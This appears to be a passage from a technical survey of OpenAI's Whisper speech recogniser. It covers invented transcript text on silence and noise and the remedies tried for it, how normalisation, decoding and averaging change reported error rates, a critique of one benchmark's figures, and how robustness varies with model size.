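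Conditioning on earlier text can spread an error, because invented text that is accepted at a low temperature becomes context for the next window. Cloudflare hosts a Whisper service with the same default thresholds and advises that turning off this conditioning may prevent loops.

Radford and colleagues added these measures one at a time and tested them on seven sets of long recordings. Average WER fell from 11.0% with none of the measures to 10.0% with all of them. The silence rule lowered it by 0.4 points and using earlier text lowered it by another 0.2, though using earlier text raised WER from 4.61% to 6.16% on one set of comedy clips. Adding fallback left all seven results unchanged, so this test gives no evidence that it helps.

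The checks also depend on the software that runs Whisper. OpenAI's *Avoid computing higher temperatures on no_speech segments*, a change to its code, skipped the retries for windows that looked silent. It also skipped them when Whisper produced looping text over probable silence, and a later step failed to discard that text. OpenAI's *Bugfix* corrected this. According to Zolkepli, vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers, has no settings for the no-speech, log-probability or compression thresholds, or for conditioning on earlier text. A developer who moves Whisper to such a program may lose these protections without noticing.

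### Inventions in real interviews

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues measured invented text in an early and influential paper, *Careless Whisper* (2024). In April and May 2023, they sent 13,140 clips, each about a sentence long, to OpenAI's hosted Whisper service. The clips came from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

The researchers transcribed the clips twice, looked for transcripts that differed between runs and were longer than the true text, and checked these by hand. They confirmed invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because the method misses invented text that is the same in both runs.

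Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the invented passages harmful. The harmful passages described violence, contained made-up facts such as names or health conditions, or imitated an authority such as a broadcaster. After one speaker described calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller".

The rate of invented text was 1.7% for people with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Koenecke and colleagues suspected that pauses were a cause, since 41% of the average recording from a person with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for the others. Pauses seem to be only a modest part of the explanation, because in their statistical model, going from 15% to 41% raises the odds of invented text by a factor of only about 1.3.

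When the researchers retested the 187 clips in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. Some of the improvement was likely due to chance, because they had chosen clips that had already failed. But 312 of the 374 earlier transcripts of these clips had contained invented text, so most of the drop probably came from changes to the service.

Koenecke and colleagues found no invented text when they ran the same clips through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. The comparison favoured the competitors because it used only clips on which Whisper had failed. Other systems also hallucinate. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four newer recognisers, including Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, produced text for 25% to 36% of noise-only files.

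### Clips with no speech

Barański and colleagues ran large-v3 on 301,317 clips of environmental sounds, artificial noise and silence, after removing any clip whose labels suggested voices or music. The model produced text for 40.3% of the clips. "Thank you" made up a quarter of these outputs and "thanks for watching" a tenth. Only 9.1% of the outputs contained loops, so a repetition test would have missed most of them.

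Clip length affected how often Whisper large-v3 invented text more than the kind of sound did. In a test that cut or joined 200 sounds to fixed lengths, the model wrote text on 52.1% of one-second clips, 11.6% of ten-second clips and 62.3% of 30-second clips. Across six broad categories of sound, the rate varied only between 31% and 49%. The same sound often produced different text at different lengths.

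They then added non-speech audio before or after 80 short recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly. A loop or a known stock phrase appeared in 0.3% of the transcripts with one second of added sound and in 44.5% with 30 seconds. When the noise also covered the speech, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 9 dB, the rate rose only to 46.1%. At moderate noise levels, long stretches without speech evidently cause more of these errors than noise over the speech does.

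Beam search tracks several candidate transcripts. In this experiment, going from one candidate to five raised the share of files with detected hallucinations from 19.5% to 28.2% when the noise didn't overlap the speech. Radford and colleagues had recommended five candidates to reduce loops, but the reported share of files with loops stayed at about 15%, while the share with stock phrases roughly tripled, from 5% to 15%.

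Published hallucination rates for the same model differ widely, partly because researchers define hallucination differently. On 42 clips of quiet room sound, Zolkepli found that large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% but produced some output, if only a full stop, for all of them. Settings also affect the rate. With the default no-speech threshold, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) measured 76.08% on UrbanSound8K in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, while Wang and colleagues had found 99.97% on the same dataset.

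Ordinary speech tests barely show the problem, because their clips start and end with the speech. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips on which large-v3 looped or wrote words where a detector found no voice. Such clips made up 54.7% of AudioSet, which consists of uncut YouTube audio, 2.94% of the AMI meetings and 0.01% of a curated collection of clean speech.

### Inventions when someone is speaking

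Invented text is harder to tell from a bad mishearing when a clip contains speech. Atwany and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a language model, to check each transcript against the reference for hallucinations. They tested 20 recognisers on up to 1,000 clips from each of many datasets. The table gives some of large-v3's results in per cent.

| Test | WER | Clips judged to contain a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
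| LibriSpeech | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| LibriSpeech with noise | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Mock medical consultations | 19.2 | 4.5 |
| AMI meetings | 23.4 | 10.1 |
| US Supreme Court hearings | 18.8 | 15.4 |
| Speech and shouting in homes | 32.4 | 15.8 |

WER is a poor guide to how often Whisper invents text. It was about the same for the medical consultations and the court hearings, but the court transcripts contained hallucinations more than three times as often.

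Atwany and colleagues also measured how much each dataset differs from LibriSpeech by comparing a model's average internal values when it processes each one. This difference correlated with the rise in hallucinations (correlation 0.91). The datasets differ in more than sound quality, so the correlation doesn't show that poor audio caused the hallucinations.

The judge's decisions are also uncertain. In a sample of very inaccurate transcripts, the judge agreed with a human annotator on 60%, while two humans agreed with each other on 71%. Some of the "hallucinations" may be severe mishearings, so small differences between models mean little.

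### Where inventions arise inside the model

Sayed, Singh and colleagues (September 2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, looked for the point inside a recogniser where the text stops depending on the audio. They studied two English Conformer models from NVIDIA, but not Whisper. One uses CTC, and the other is a transducer, which has a small network that tracks the tokens written so far.

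Researchers skipped one encoder layer at a time and counted the transcripts that shared no run of four words with the reference or were far too long. Skipping a middle layer raised the share of such transcripts by at most 8.5 percentage points, but skipping the last layer raised it by 94 to 99 points in the CTC model and 42 to 88 points in the transducer.

The damaged models produced gibberish or repetition. A language model checked a sample of 354 of their transcripts and found no fluent inventions. Losing the connection to the audio may be necessary for a hallucination, but it wasn't enough to produce one in these two models. Whisper's much larger decoder could plausibly produce fluent inventions, but this experiment didn't test that.

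The study also gives reason to doubt automatic counts of hallucinations. The same rule flagged 185 transcripts from the unaltered CTC model, but the language model confirmed a fluent invention in only 1 of them. For the unaltered transducer, it confirmed 8 of 116. Most of the rest were ordinary errors in short sentences.

Wang and colleagues switched off attention heads, the parts of a layer that gather information from other positions, in the decoder of Whisper large-v3. Disabling three of the 20 heads in each layer cut the hallucination rate on UrbanSound8K from 99.97% to 24.10%, but raised WER on clean LibriSpeech from 2.12% to 3.57%. They disabled the same three head numbers in all 32 layers, or 96 of 640 heads, although heads with the same number in different layers have no special connection.

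Aparin, Popov and colleagues lowered large-v3's hallucination rate from 86.88% to 27.33% by changing the encoder's output instead (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, 2026). Hallucination therefore doesn't seem to be confined to one part of Whisper. The encoder's output can be used to predict when invented text is likely, and changes to either the encoder or the decoder can prevent many hallucinations.

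### Removing audio without speech

An application can use a voice activity detector to send Whisper only the speech. Barański and colleagues compared this with other remedies on short speech recordings that had non-speech sounds added before or after. The table gives their results in per cent.

| Remedy | Files with detected hallucinations | WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 | 104.8 |
| Whisper's option to skip silences over 20 seconds | 14.6 | 39.8 |
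| WebRTC detector | 12.5 | 68.3 |
| Deleting loops and known phrases from the text | 0.0 | 17.1 |
| Silero detector | 0.2 | 8.0 |
| Silero detector and deletion | 0.0 | 6.5 |

The choice of detector matters. The deletion method always gives a count of zero because the researchers counted only the loops and phrases that it deletes. A phrase list also can't safely include "thank you", the most common invented phrase, because people often say it.

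Silero performs worse on some other sounds. Wang and colleagues cite 61% accuracy for a later version on ESC-50, the collection of environmental sounds, so about four in ten noise clips would still reach Whisper. Barański and colleagues' rate may look better because they counted only loops and listed phrases.

Speech detectors seem to discard very little clean speech. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tested WhisperX, a version of Whisper with a built-in detector. It produced text for an average of 5.24% of clips from three non-speech collections and rejected none of the LibriSpeech recordings. But LibriSpeech consists of audiobook readings, which are easy to detect. A detector must also find speech in the noise that causes Whisper's errors, and neither study measured how much masked speech it removes. Mansoor and colleagues' tests of whispered messages show that the loss can be severe.

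Lowering Whisper's no-speech threshold is a simpler way to reduce hallucinations. For the medium model, lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 cut the average hallucination rate from 29.5% to 13.1%, but raised the share of LibriSpeech recordings the model rejected from 0.14% to 0.80%. Large-v3 benefited much less from a smaller reduction to 0.5, which left its rate at 46%.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala propose a different method, which removes a pattern linked to hallucination from the decoder's internal values when Whisper detects likely silence. It lowered large-v3's average hallucination rate to 4.09%, slightly better than WhisperX. But it rejected 2.86% of the clean LibriSpeech recordings and raised WER on them from 4.06% to 6.17%. A separate detector would probably work better for developers who can run one.

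### Fine-tuning on silence and noise

Developers can also train Whisper to return nothing when there is no speech. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned only the three groups of heads they had identified, using 105 hours of noise and music paired with empty transcripts. The hallucination rate on UrbanSound8K fell from 99.97% to 15.51%, while WER on clean LibriSpeech rose only from 2.12% to 2.19%. When they trained the whole decoder the same way, the hallucination rate fell to 0.01% but WER reached 100%, evidently because the model had learned to return no text for any audio, including speech.

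Tests on clean audiobooks may miss a milder version of the same failure. Zolkepli therefore tested models on synthetic speech containing phrases that Whisper often invents, such as "thank you for watching", so that the phrase was the correct transcript. The Malay version of turbo, whose training included non-speech audio, wrote words for 9.3% of environmental sounds, compared with 80.7% for the original turbo. But it recovered only 41.1% of the spoken phrases, compared with 68.0% for the original, and wrote nothing for 58% of clips of repeated speech. Specialising in Malay probably caused part of this loss, since the phrases came from 83 languages.

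A more controlled experiment by Zolkepli supports the same concern. He fine-tuned large-v3 in 33 ways, each with and without synthetic recordings of the phrases. Including the recordings improved phrase recovery in 32 of the 33 pairs, and in 31 it reduced the number of words the model produced from real non-speech audio.

In the version Zolkepli considers best, hallucinations on quiet room sound fell from 61.9% to 2.4%, and phrase recovery rose from 69.8% to 82.7%. The same set-up without the spoken phrases wrote words on far fewer of the real non-speech clips, 15.0% compared with 47.8%, but recovered only 51.1% of the phrases. Recovery may improve less for real voices, because the training and test phrases both came from speech synthesisers. Zolkepli's preferred version also made more errors on ordinary speech. Its WER on LibriSpeech rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, and its average character error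 rate across 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%.

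## How test design changes the reported error rate

The same Whisper model can get quite different error rates on the same recordings. In OpenAI's tests on AMI's distant-microphone recordings, the medium model's WER was 36.0% with one decoding method and 43.0% with another. The rules for comparing texts, the method of averaging and the definition of the noise level also change the result, sometimes by more than moderate noise or echo does. A baseline error rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model, so the damage from an attack should be measured against a baseline from the same test.

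### Which differences count as errors

Suppose a customer says "um I'm paying ten dollars for the grey coat", and Whisper writes "I am paying $10 for the gray coat". Compared word by word, the transcript has five errors against nine reference words, a WER of 56%, although a reader would see nothing wrong. Text normalisation removes such differences before errors are counted. OpenAI's English normaliser deletes fillers such as "um", expands contractions, writes amounts in digits and converts British spellings to American ones, which makes these two sentences identical.

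Radford and colleagues found that normalisation lowered WER by up to 50% on several datasets, usually because of a quirk in the reference transcripts, such as a space in the middle of every contraction. They wrote the normalisation rules by looking for harmless differences between Whisper's output and the reference transcripts, so they checked whether the rules favoured Whisper over other models. An independently written normaliser gave similar results on most datasets, but their rules lowered Whisper's WER significantly more on two collections of phone calls and one of read news.

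The normaliser can even change which model looks better. *Analyzing and Fine-Tuning Whisper Models for Multilingual Pilot Speech Transcription* (2025) tests Whisper models on speech from aircraft cockpits. Large had a lower WER than turbo before normalisation (68.5% against 70.2%), but a higher one with OpenAI's English rules (52.1% against 48.9%). *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026) reports a similar reversal in recordings from the European Parliament. Prompting large-v3 to write numbers as words raised its WER by about half a percentage point when the researchers normalised numbers. Without that step, the prompted version had a slightly lower WER (8.38% against 8.46% in English), partly because its numbers matched the format of the references.

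Normalisation can also hide real errors. For languages other than English, OpenAI's rules substitute a space for every character that Unicode classes as a mark. These marks include the vowel signs attached to consonants in Hindi, Tamil and related scripts. The Hindi word for "book", *kitāb*, becomes the separate letters k, t and b. A misspelling with the wrong first vowel becomes the same three letters, so the error is not counted.

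Text normalisation has a large effect on published error rates. The blogger thennal10, in *Whisper's evaluated metrics are kind of wrong for a bunch of languages*, put the WER for Tamil at 54.9%, compared with 23.1% under OpenAI's rules. The problem also appears at lower error rates. In Collabora's *breaking language barriers fine tuning whisper for hindi*, a version of Whisper small fine-tuned for Hindi had a WER of 10.1% with OpenAI's normaliser and 17.4% with one designed for Indian languages.

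Some languages need extra rules for scoring transcripts. In *CoSE-E* (2026), a test of speech that mixes languages, Google's Gemini 3 Flash transcribed some Chinese recordings in traditional characters. Converting the same transcripts to simplified characters cut the model's WER from 16.7% to 9.0%.

The reference transcripts also affect the reported error rate. *asr_eval* (2026) describes fine-tuning Whisper medium on Russian voice messages. After 800 training steps, its WER had improved by about 3% on the original references, but not at all on references that listed every acceptable way of writing each phrase. The model had apparently learned the transcribers' habits. Researchers who fine-tune Whisper on noisy speech could mistake the same effect for better recognition.

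Some tests have no human transcripts. *SSNAPS* (2026), a paper on separating voices from noise, uses the recogniser's own transcript of the clean audio as the reference. The resulting error rate measures how much the noise changed the output, so a word the recogniser gets wrong in the same way both times counts as correct.

### Decoding settings

Radford and colleagues tested each model with greedy decoding, and again with a search over five candidates plus temperature fallback. The table gives the medium model's WER in per cent.

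| Recordings | Greedy | Five candidates and fallback |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| CallHome phone calls | 16.4 | 15.3 |
| CORAAL interviews | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| CHiME-6 dinner parties | 26.4 | 27.6 |
| AMI meetings, headset | 16.6 | 17.6 |
| AMI meetings, distant microphone | 36.0 | 43.0 |

Compared with greedy decoding, the more thorough search with fallback lowered error rates on audiobooks, phone calls and interviews, but raised them on dinner parties and meetings. It also increased the measured effect of distance. Moving from the headset to the distant microphone added 19.4 percentage points to the error rate with greedy decoding and 25.4 with the search and fallback. On the distant microphone, the medium model had a slightly lower error rate than the original large model with greedy decoding (36.0% against 36.9%), but its rate was almost six points higher with the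 search and fallback (43.0% against 37.1%).

It isn't clear why. A wider search may favour stock phrases when the audio is poor, as it did in Barański and colleagues' tests with non-speech sounds. But Radford and colleagues changed the search and the fallback together, so their results don't show the effect of each change separately.

Other tests suggest that searching over several candidates affects WER more than fallback does. In *Whisper-LM* (2025), which covers languages with little training data, turning off fallback made almost no difference to WER, while turning off the search changed it by 3% to 17% on average, depending on model size. The search had less effect in *Benchmarking Multilingual Speech Models on Pashto* (2026), where going from one candidate to five changed large-v3's WER by less than 1.5 points on 100 recordings. That study used greedy decoding for its main results to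 avoid the randomness of fallback.

A limit on output length can matter much more than either setting. *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026) covers speech from people with dysarthria, a disorder affecting the muscles used for speaking. Whisper small first scored a CER of 103.57%. The recordings averaged only 2.4 seconds, but the model could write up to 200 tokens for each, which left room for it to repeat phrases many times. The researchers then blocked repeated phrases, searched over five candidates and set the limit according to each recording's length. Together, these changes lowered the CER by 26 points.

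The same changes lowered CER by only 1.9 to 4.6 points for versions of the model fine-tuned on such speech, because those versions rarely looped. The first settings therefore exaggerated the benefit of fine-tuning by more than 20 points. The same could happen in a noise test that compares a model prone to loops with one that isn't.

The language setting also affects the reported error rate. In *CoSE-E*, when users didn't specify a language, turbo picked one of the two languages in a mixed recording and translated the rest into English. Even a good translation counts as many errors when it is scored against a reference transcript.

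### Averaging over recordings

A test produces an edit count eᵢ and a reference length Nᵢ for each recording i, and researchers can combine them in two ways. *Evaluating Tibetan Speech Recognition Across Dialects and Adaptation Regimes* (2026) sets out both:

Corpus-level WER = Σ eᵢ / Σ Nᵢ

Per-utterance WER = (1/n) Σ (eᵢ / Nᵢ)

Corpus-level word error rate gives every word equal weight, while averaging the error rates of individual recordings gives every recording equal weight. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) treats the corpus-level version as the standard definition.

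Corpus-level word error rate (WER) and average per-utterance WER can differ greatly when the model makes many errors on short recordings. Suppose a test has two recordings. In the first, someone says "lights off" and the model makes five errors, a WER of 250%. The second has 98 words and also five errors, a WER of 5.1%. The corpus-level WER is 10 errors in 100 words, or 10%, while the per-utterance average is about 128%.

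*Too Good to Be True* (2026) examines the use of speech recognisers to judge noise-reduction programs. Looping made Whisper's word accuracy (100% minus WER) fall as low as −2,061% on one recording, which is a WER of 2,161%. In a per-utterance average over 1,000 recordings, this single file would add about two percentage points, nearly as much as simulated echo added to Whisper small's WER.

The better average depends on the use. Corpus-level WER suits someone correcting long transcripts, because it is roughly proportional to the number of corrections needed. For a device that carries out short commands, the per-utterance average or the share of commands with any error may be more informative. Neither average shows how bad the worst recordings are. Boson AI used the 90th percentile for that.

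Both averages also depend on which recordings were in the test. Researchers often estimate this uncertainty with a bootstrap, which draws a new set of recordings at random from the test, allowing repeats, and recalculates the WER. The Tibetan study did this 10,000 times. But if a test has many recordings from only a few speakers, the resulting interval mostly shows how much the score would vary with other sentences from the same people, rather than with new speakers.

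### Silence and the signal-to-noise ratio

An SNR also depends on whether researchers include a clip's pauses when they measure the power of the speech. Radford and colleagues apparently did. *Moonshine* (2024), which describes small recognisers for live transcription, removes the quiet sections first. If a fraction q of a clip is silent, its average power is 1 − q times the power during speech, so

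SNR while someone is speaking = whole-clip SNR − 10 log₁₀(1 − q)

In *Neyshekar* (2026), a collection of 62,279 clips of people reading Persian aloud, the median clip is 30% silent. If the SNR over the whole of such a clip is 0 dB, the SNR during speech is about 1.5 dB. For a clip that is half silent, it is 3 dB. A test that includes pauses is therefore easier than one that removes them at the same reported SNR.

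A 1.5 dB difference matters more in heavy noise. In Pranida and colleagues' Sundanese test, WER rose by 20 points between 0 dB and −5 dB, or about 6 points for every 1.5 dB. Between 20 dB and 15 dB, the same shift would change WER by only about a tenth of a point.

Researchers have to estimate the SNR of recordings made in real noise because they don't have the speech and noise as separate signals. *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (2025) compares the power during speech with the power during pauses. This works only if the pauses still contain the background noise. In about two thirds of the *Neyshekar* clips, the recording device or its software had silenced the pauses, which would make almost any recording look clean by this method.

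### Two sets of results from one benchmark

*Whisper-RIR-Mega* shows that a reported WER may not mean what most readers would assume. The benchmark tests five Whisper models on 1,600 LibriSpeech recordings, with and without simulated echo from one room per recording. The first version of the paper reported clean WERs near 99%, with echo adding only 0.12 to 1.07 points. The March 2026 revision reports clean WERs from 29.0% for large-v3 to 54.9% for tiny, with echo adding 2.31 to 15.50 points.

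Both sets of error rates for clean audio are far too high. The benchmark takes its speech from LibriSpeech's clean test set, on which Radford and colleagues measured an error rate of 7.6% for Whisper tiny with greedy decoding.

A difference in capitalisation probably explains the first version. LibriSpeech's references are all in capitals, and the sample code on the dataset page for *Whisper-RIR-Mega* compares them with Whisper's output without normalisation. If the reference is "I LEFT THE LAMP ON" and Whisper writes "I left the lamp on", only "I" matches, and WER is 80%. Over a whole audiobook, nearly every word would count as wrong even without echo, so echo could add almost nothing to the WER.

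The revised results need a different explanation. The table's "out of 1,600" columns give each reported word error rate multiplied by the number of recordings.

| Model | Clean WER (%) | Out of 1,600 | Echo WER (%) | Out of 1,600 | Clean CER (%) | Echo CER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 54.88 | 878 | 70.38 | 1,126 | 3.72 | 7.52 |
| base | 46.50 | 744 | 57.94 | 927 | 3.08 | 4.88 |
| small | 35.88 | 574 | 43.31 | 693 | 2.05 | 3.04 |
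| medium | 30.06 | 481 | 36.00 | 576 | 1.90 | 2.38 |
| large-v3 | 29.00 | 464 | 31.31 | 501 | 3.07 | 4.51 |

All ten WERs match multiples of 1/1600 to the two decimal places given. Only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals fit such a multiple, so the probability of ten matches by chance is about one in 90 million. There is no reason for a real WER to follow this pattern. LibriSpeech recordings average about 20 words, so a WER calculated over the whole corpus would be a multiple of roughly 1/32,000, and an average of per-recording WERs would combine fractions with many different denominators.

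The column probably gives the share of recordings with at least one error, although the paper calls it mean WER. The character error rates support this inference. An English word and the space after it average between five and six characters, and a wrong word contains at least one wrong character. Tiny's clean CER of 3.72% is therefore compatible with a WER of up to about 20%, or about 40% if every error were a missing or extra space, which makes two words wrong at once. Both limits are well below the 54.9% in the column.

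A small mistake in the scoring code could have caused this. The paper uses JiWER to calculate WER and lists "whitespace collapse" among its normalisation steps. Jitsi's *transforms*, the documentation for JiWER, warns that one of its whitespace functions removes ordinary spaces by default, so "hello world" becomes "helloworld". If the paper's code used that function, each sentence would count as a single word, either right or wrong. The evaluation code is public, so readers can check this.

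Two other results from the same author also point to much lower word error rates (WERs). In Goswami's RIR-Mega-Speech test, Whisper small had a WER of 5.20% on clean LibriSpeech speech, compared with 35.88% here. *Whisper-Medium fine-tuned for reverberant speech (Whisper-RIR-Mega)* reports a WER of 4.3% for a fine-tuned medium model on this benchmark and describes its accuracy as the same as the original medium model's. The benchmark paper reports 30.06% and 36.00% for the original model.

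If the inference is right, echo caused errors in another 248 of tiny's 1,600 transcripts and another 37 of large-v3's. These increases of 15.5 and 2.3 percentage points in the share of transcripts with errors aren't comparable with increases in WER from other studies.

The paper's main conclusion, that echo does steadily less damage as models get larger, also depends on the measure. It holds in the column labelled WER, but echo raised large-v3's CER by 1.44 points, more than it raised small's (0.99) or medium's (0.48). Large-v3 had the fewest imperfect transcripts, but its errors were evidently longer. A few repeated phrases or invented sentences could explain this, although the paper doesn't report how the errors were distributed.

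The paper also describes the room impulse responses as real and measured, but they come from a collection that Goswami (2025), in *RIR-Mega*, describes as entirely simulated, using rectangular rooms. A reader who relied on the newer paper alone would think Whisper had been tested with the acoustics of real rooms.

### What a baseline report should state

Checking the clean WER against published results for the same model and speech would have exposed the problem in both versions of *Whisper-RIR-Mega*. It takes a few minutes and is worth doing before reading any results for noise or echo. To be usable as a baseline, a report should state:

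- the exact model version, the program that ran it and the language setting
- the number of candidates, the temperatures and any limit on output length
- who or what produced the references, and the normalisation code
- whether the average weights words or recordings equally, and how many recordings and speakers it covers
- how the researchers calculated SNR, including their treatment of pauses and echo
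- whether the noise and room acoustics were recorded or simulated
- the clean WER from the same set-up, with substitutions, deletions and insertions listed separately

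## Small and large models compared

Larger Whisper models make fewer errors than smaller ones in almost every kind of bad audio. In English, the small model has most of this advantage with less than a sixth of the large model's parameters. Bad audio adds fewer percentage points to a larger model's error rate than to a smaller model's, but the proportional increase can be just as large.

### Dinner parties

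The CHiME-6 recordings come from real dinner parties, where people cook, eat and talk over one another. Radford and colleagues used the audio from microphones the guests wore at their ears, so the difficulty comes more from casual speech, household noise and other voices than from distance. The table gives the word error rates (%) they reported with greedy decoding on these recordings and on LibriSpeech's clean test set.

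| Model | LibriSpeech, clean | CHiME-6 | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 7.6 | 49.6 | 42.0 | 6.5 |
| base | 5.0 | 40.2 | 35.2 | 8.0 |
| small | 3.4 | 29.3 | 25.9 | 8.6 |
| medium | 2.9 | 26.4 | 23.5 | 9.1 |
| large-v2 | 2.7 | 25.5 | 22.8 | 9.4 |

Large-v2's error rate on the dinner party recordings was 24.1 points lower than tiny's. Small's was 20.3 points lower and medium's 23.2, so doubling the parameters from medium to large-v2 lowered the error rate by less than one point. Large-v2 did worse than medium on some recordings, including the CallHome phone calls, where its WER was 17.6% compared with medium's 16.4%.

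Radford and colleagues suggest that English results level off because the models are approaching human accuracy. That is plausible for audiobooks but harder to believe for dinner-party recordings, where the models get a quarter of the words wrong. Some of the remaining errors may come from overlapping voices, as in the AMI meeting recordings, and a larger model wouldn't necessarily fix those.

Larger models reduce errors more in languages with less training data. On volunteers' recordings from Common Voice, small, medium and large-v2 had WERs of 14.5%, 11.2% and 9.4% in English, but 30.5%, 18.8% and 14.4% in Finnish. A developer who finds small accurate enough for English would still have good reason to use a larger model for Finnish.

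Small models also do better when trained on only one language. Tiny.en, the English-only version, had a WER of 41.3% on CHiME-6, compared with 49.6% for the multilingual tiny. That nearly matches multilingual base, which has almost twice as many parameters. The English-only advantage falls to 3.8 points for base, 1.7 for small and 1.1 for medium. In a separate experiment, Radford and colleagues found that training on other languages and translation made small models worse at English but the largest ones slightly better.

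Larger models transcribe noisy speech more accurately, but greater size reduces some kinds of error more than others. Radford and colleagues found that larger models made steadily fewer mistakes in recognizing sounds, such as confusing similar-sounding words. The remaining errors were often repetition loops, missing words at the start or end of a segment, and text unrelated to the audio. This fits the later finding that large-v3 produced text for about 40% of clips with no speech.

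### A test with 114 scenarios

In *Speech Robust Bench*, Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper and other recognisers on a much wider range of problems. They took clean audiobooks and TED talks and added noise, echo, filtering and effects such as changes in pitch and speed. They also used accented speech, synthetic voices, and real recordings from CHiME-6 and AMI. The 114 scenarios include adversarial attacks, which they scored separately.

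Their metric gives more weight to failures on audio that still sounds good. In effect, the score for a scenario is

100 × (WER in the scenario − WER on clean speech) / d

where both rates are in per cent and d is the scenario's difficulty. Two programs that predict how listeners would rate sound quality supply the difficulty, rescaled to a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25. For one collection of background noise, d is about 22 at the mildest level and 92 at the harshest. A rise of five percentage points would therefore score about 22 in the mild noise but only 5 in the harsh noise.

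This stops a few extreme scenarios from dominating the average. The resulting scores are useful mainly for ranking models, because sound quality isn't the same as intelligibility and the scores are neither error rates nor percentage points. The table gives some of these scores, where lower is better.

| Category | base | medium | large-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background noise | 8.7 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
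| Echo | 17.9 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Accented speech | 30.1 | 12.4 | 11.2 |
| Special effects | 22.5 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Filtering, resampling and amplification | 88.8 | 27.8 | 12.7 |
| Meetings and dinner parties, near microphones | 47.8 | 35.5 | 34.9 |
| Meetings and dinner parties, distant microphones | 63.9 | 41.8 | 40.9 |
| Average of all nine ordinary categories | 33.6 | 15.4 | 13.0 |

Base is clearly less robust than medium and large-v2. Most of the gap between medium and large-v2 comes from one category, which includes amplifying the sound up to 40 times and cutting the sampling rate to an eighth. Without that category, medium would average 13.8 and large-v2 13.1. Medium did slightly better than large-v2 in background noise.

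Shah and colleagues also tested the models on dinner-party recordings from microphones placed in the room. Their detailed figures appear to be absolute increases in error rate over LibriSpeech, in percentage points. For large-v2, the increase was 21.6 with near microphones and 48.6 with distant ones. For tiny, it was 46.3 and 98.6. Distance roughly doubled the increase for both models.

### Size or training data

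Shah and colleagues plotted robustness against model size and hours of training audio for models from several families. Larger models tended to be more robust, while training on more hours of audio seemed to have only a minor effect.

OpenAI's experiment seems to contradict this, because cutting the training data to 0.5% roughly tripled a medium-sized model's average English WER, to 30.5%. Doubling that data to 6,811 hours lowered the average to 19.6%, and two further doublings lowered it to 14.4% and then 12.3%.

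Both results can be right because extra training data barely helped English beyond about 54,000 hours, and many of the models that Shah and colleagues compared had trained on more than that. Other languages still benefited from extra data, and the average WER across languages fell from 36.4% at about 54,000 hours to 29.2% with the full dataset.

Counting hours also treats very different kinds of audio as equal. Shah and colleagues list 60,000 hours for one version of wav2vec 2.0, but most of that was audio without transcripts. In OpenAI's tests, this model had a WER of 1.8% on the LibriSpeech audiobooks and 56.3% on the CHiME-6 dinner party recordings. Whisper tiny, with about an eighth as many parameters, made four times as many errors on the audiobooks but fewer on the dinner party recordings, where wav2vec 2.0's larger size didn't make up for unsuitable training audio.

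Comparing Whisper models with one another is a better test of the effect of size, because tiny, base, small, medium and the original large all trained on the same data. *Objective Intelligibility Prediction Using Distance Metrics on Speech Foundation Model Representations* (Behringer and Brendel, 2026) notes that large-v3 trained on far more audio. Some of large-v3's advantage over the smaller models may therefore come from the additional data.

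Behringer and Brendel's results also suggest that large models' errors correspond more closely to what people find hard to understand. Using English speech passed through six codecs, some of it with noise, they compared the change in each model's transcript, measured as word error rate, with the share of words that listeners got right. The correlation was −0.62 for tiny, −0.63 for base and −0.72 for large-v3. An error from tiny is therefore a somewhat weaker sign that the recording itself is unclear.

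### Lost points and multiplied errors

In *SQuTR*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five sizes of Whisper on the same noisy speech. They synthesised 11,505 English search queries in 100 voices and added noise from places such as metro stations, cafés and kitchens. The table gives WER in per cent, and the last two columns compare clean speech with speech at 0 dB.

| Model | Clean | 10 dB | 0 dB | Rise in points | Ratio |
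|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 10.26 | 12.46 | 26.48 | 16.2 | 2.6 |
| base | 8.12 | 9.34 | 18.19 | 10.1 | 2.2 |
| small | 6.17 | 6.78 | 12.01 | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| medium | 5.21 | 5.45 | 9.72 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| large-v3 | 3.33 | 4.48 | 7.75 | 4.4 | 2.3 |

Large-v3 had the lowest error rate at every noise level, and the rate rose by fewer percentage points than any other model's. But it more than doubled, a larger relative increase than for base, small or medium. Someone who reported only ratios could conclude that medium handles noise better, despite its higher error rates.

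The way Li and colleagues prepared the audio may exaggerate large-v3's ratio. They generated three versions of each query, kept the one that a recogniser transcribed most accurately, and used a system based on large-v3 to flag clean recordings for checking. This could have removed some recordings that large-v3 transcribed poorly. If those recordings would have added one percentage point to its WER both with and without noise, the true ratio would be about 2.0 instead of 2.3. The ratio is very sensitive to such details because the clean error rate is low.

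Error ratios from other tests give mixed evidence on whether large models are more robust. In AMI, recording from a distance slightly more than doubled the error rate at every model size. The ratio of errors on dinner-party recordings to errors on audiobooks rose with model size, although those recordings contain different speech. But in Shah and colleagues' tests on LibriSpeech, background noise multiplied tiny's WER by about 2.7 and large-v2's by only 1.5. In all of these comparisons, the larger model's WER rose by fewer percentage points.

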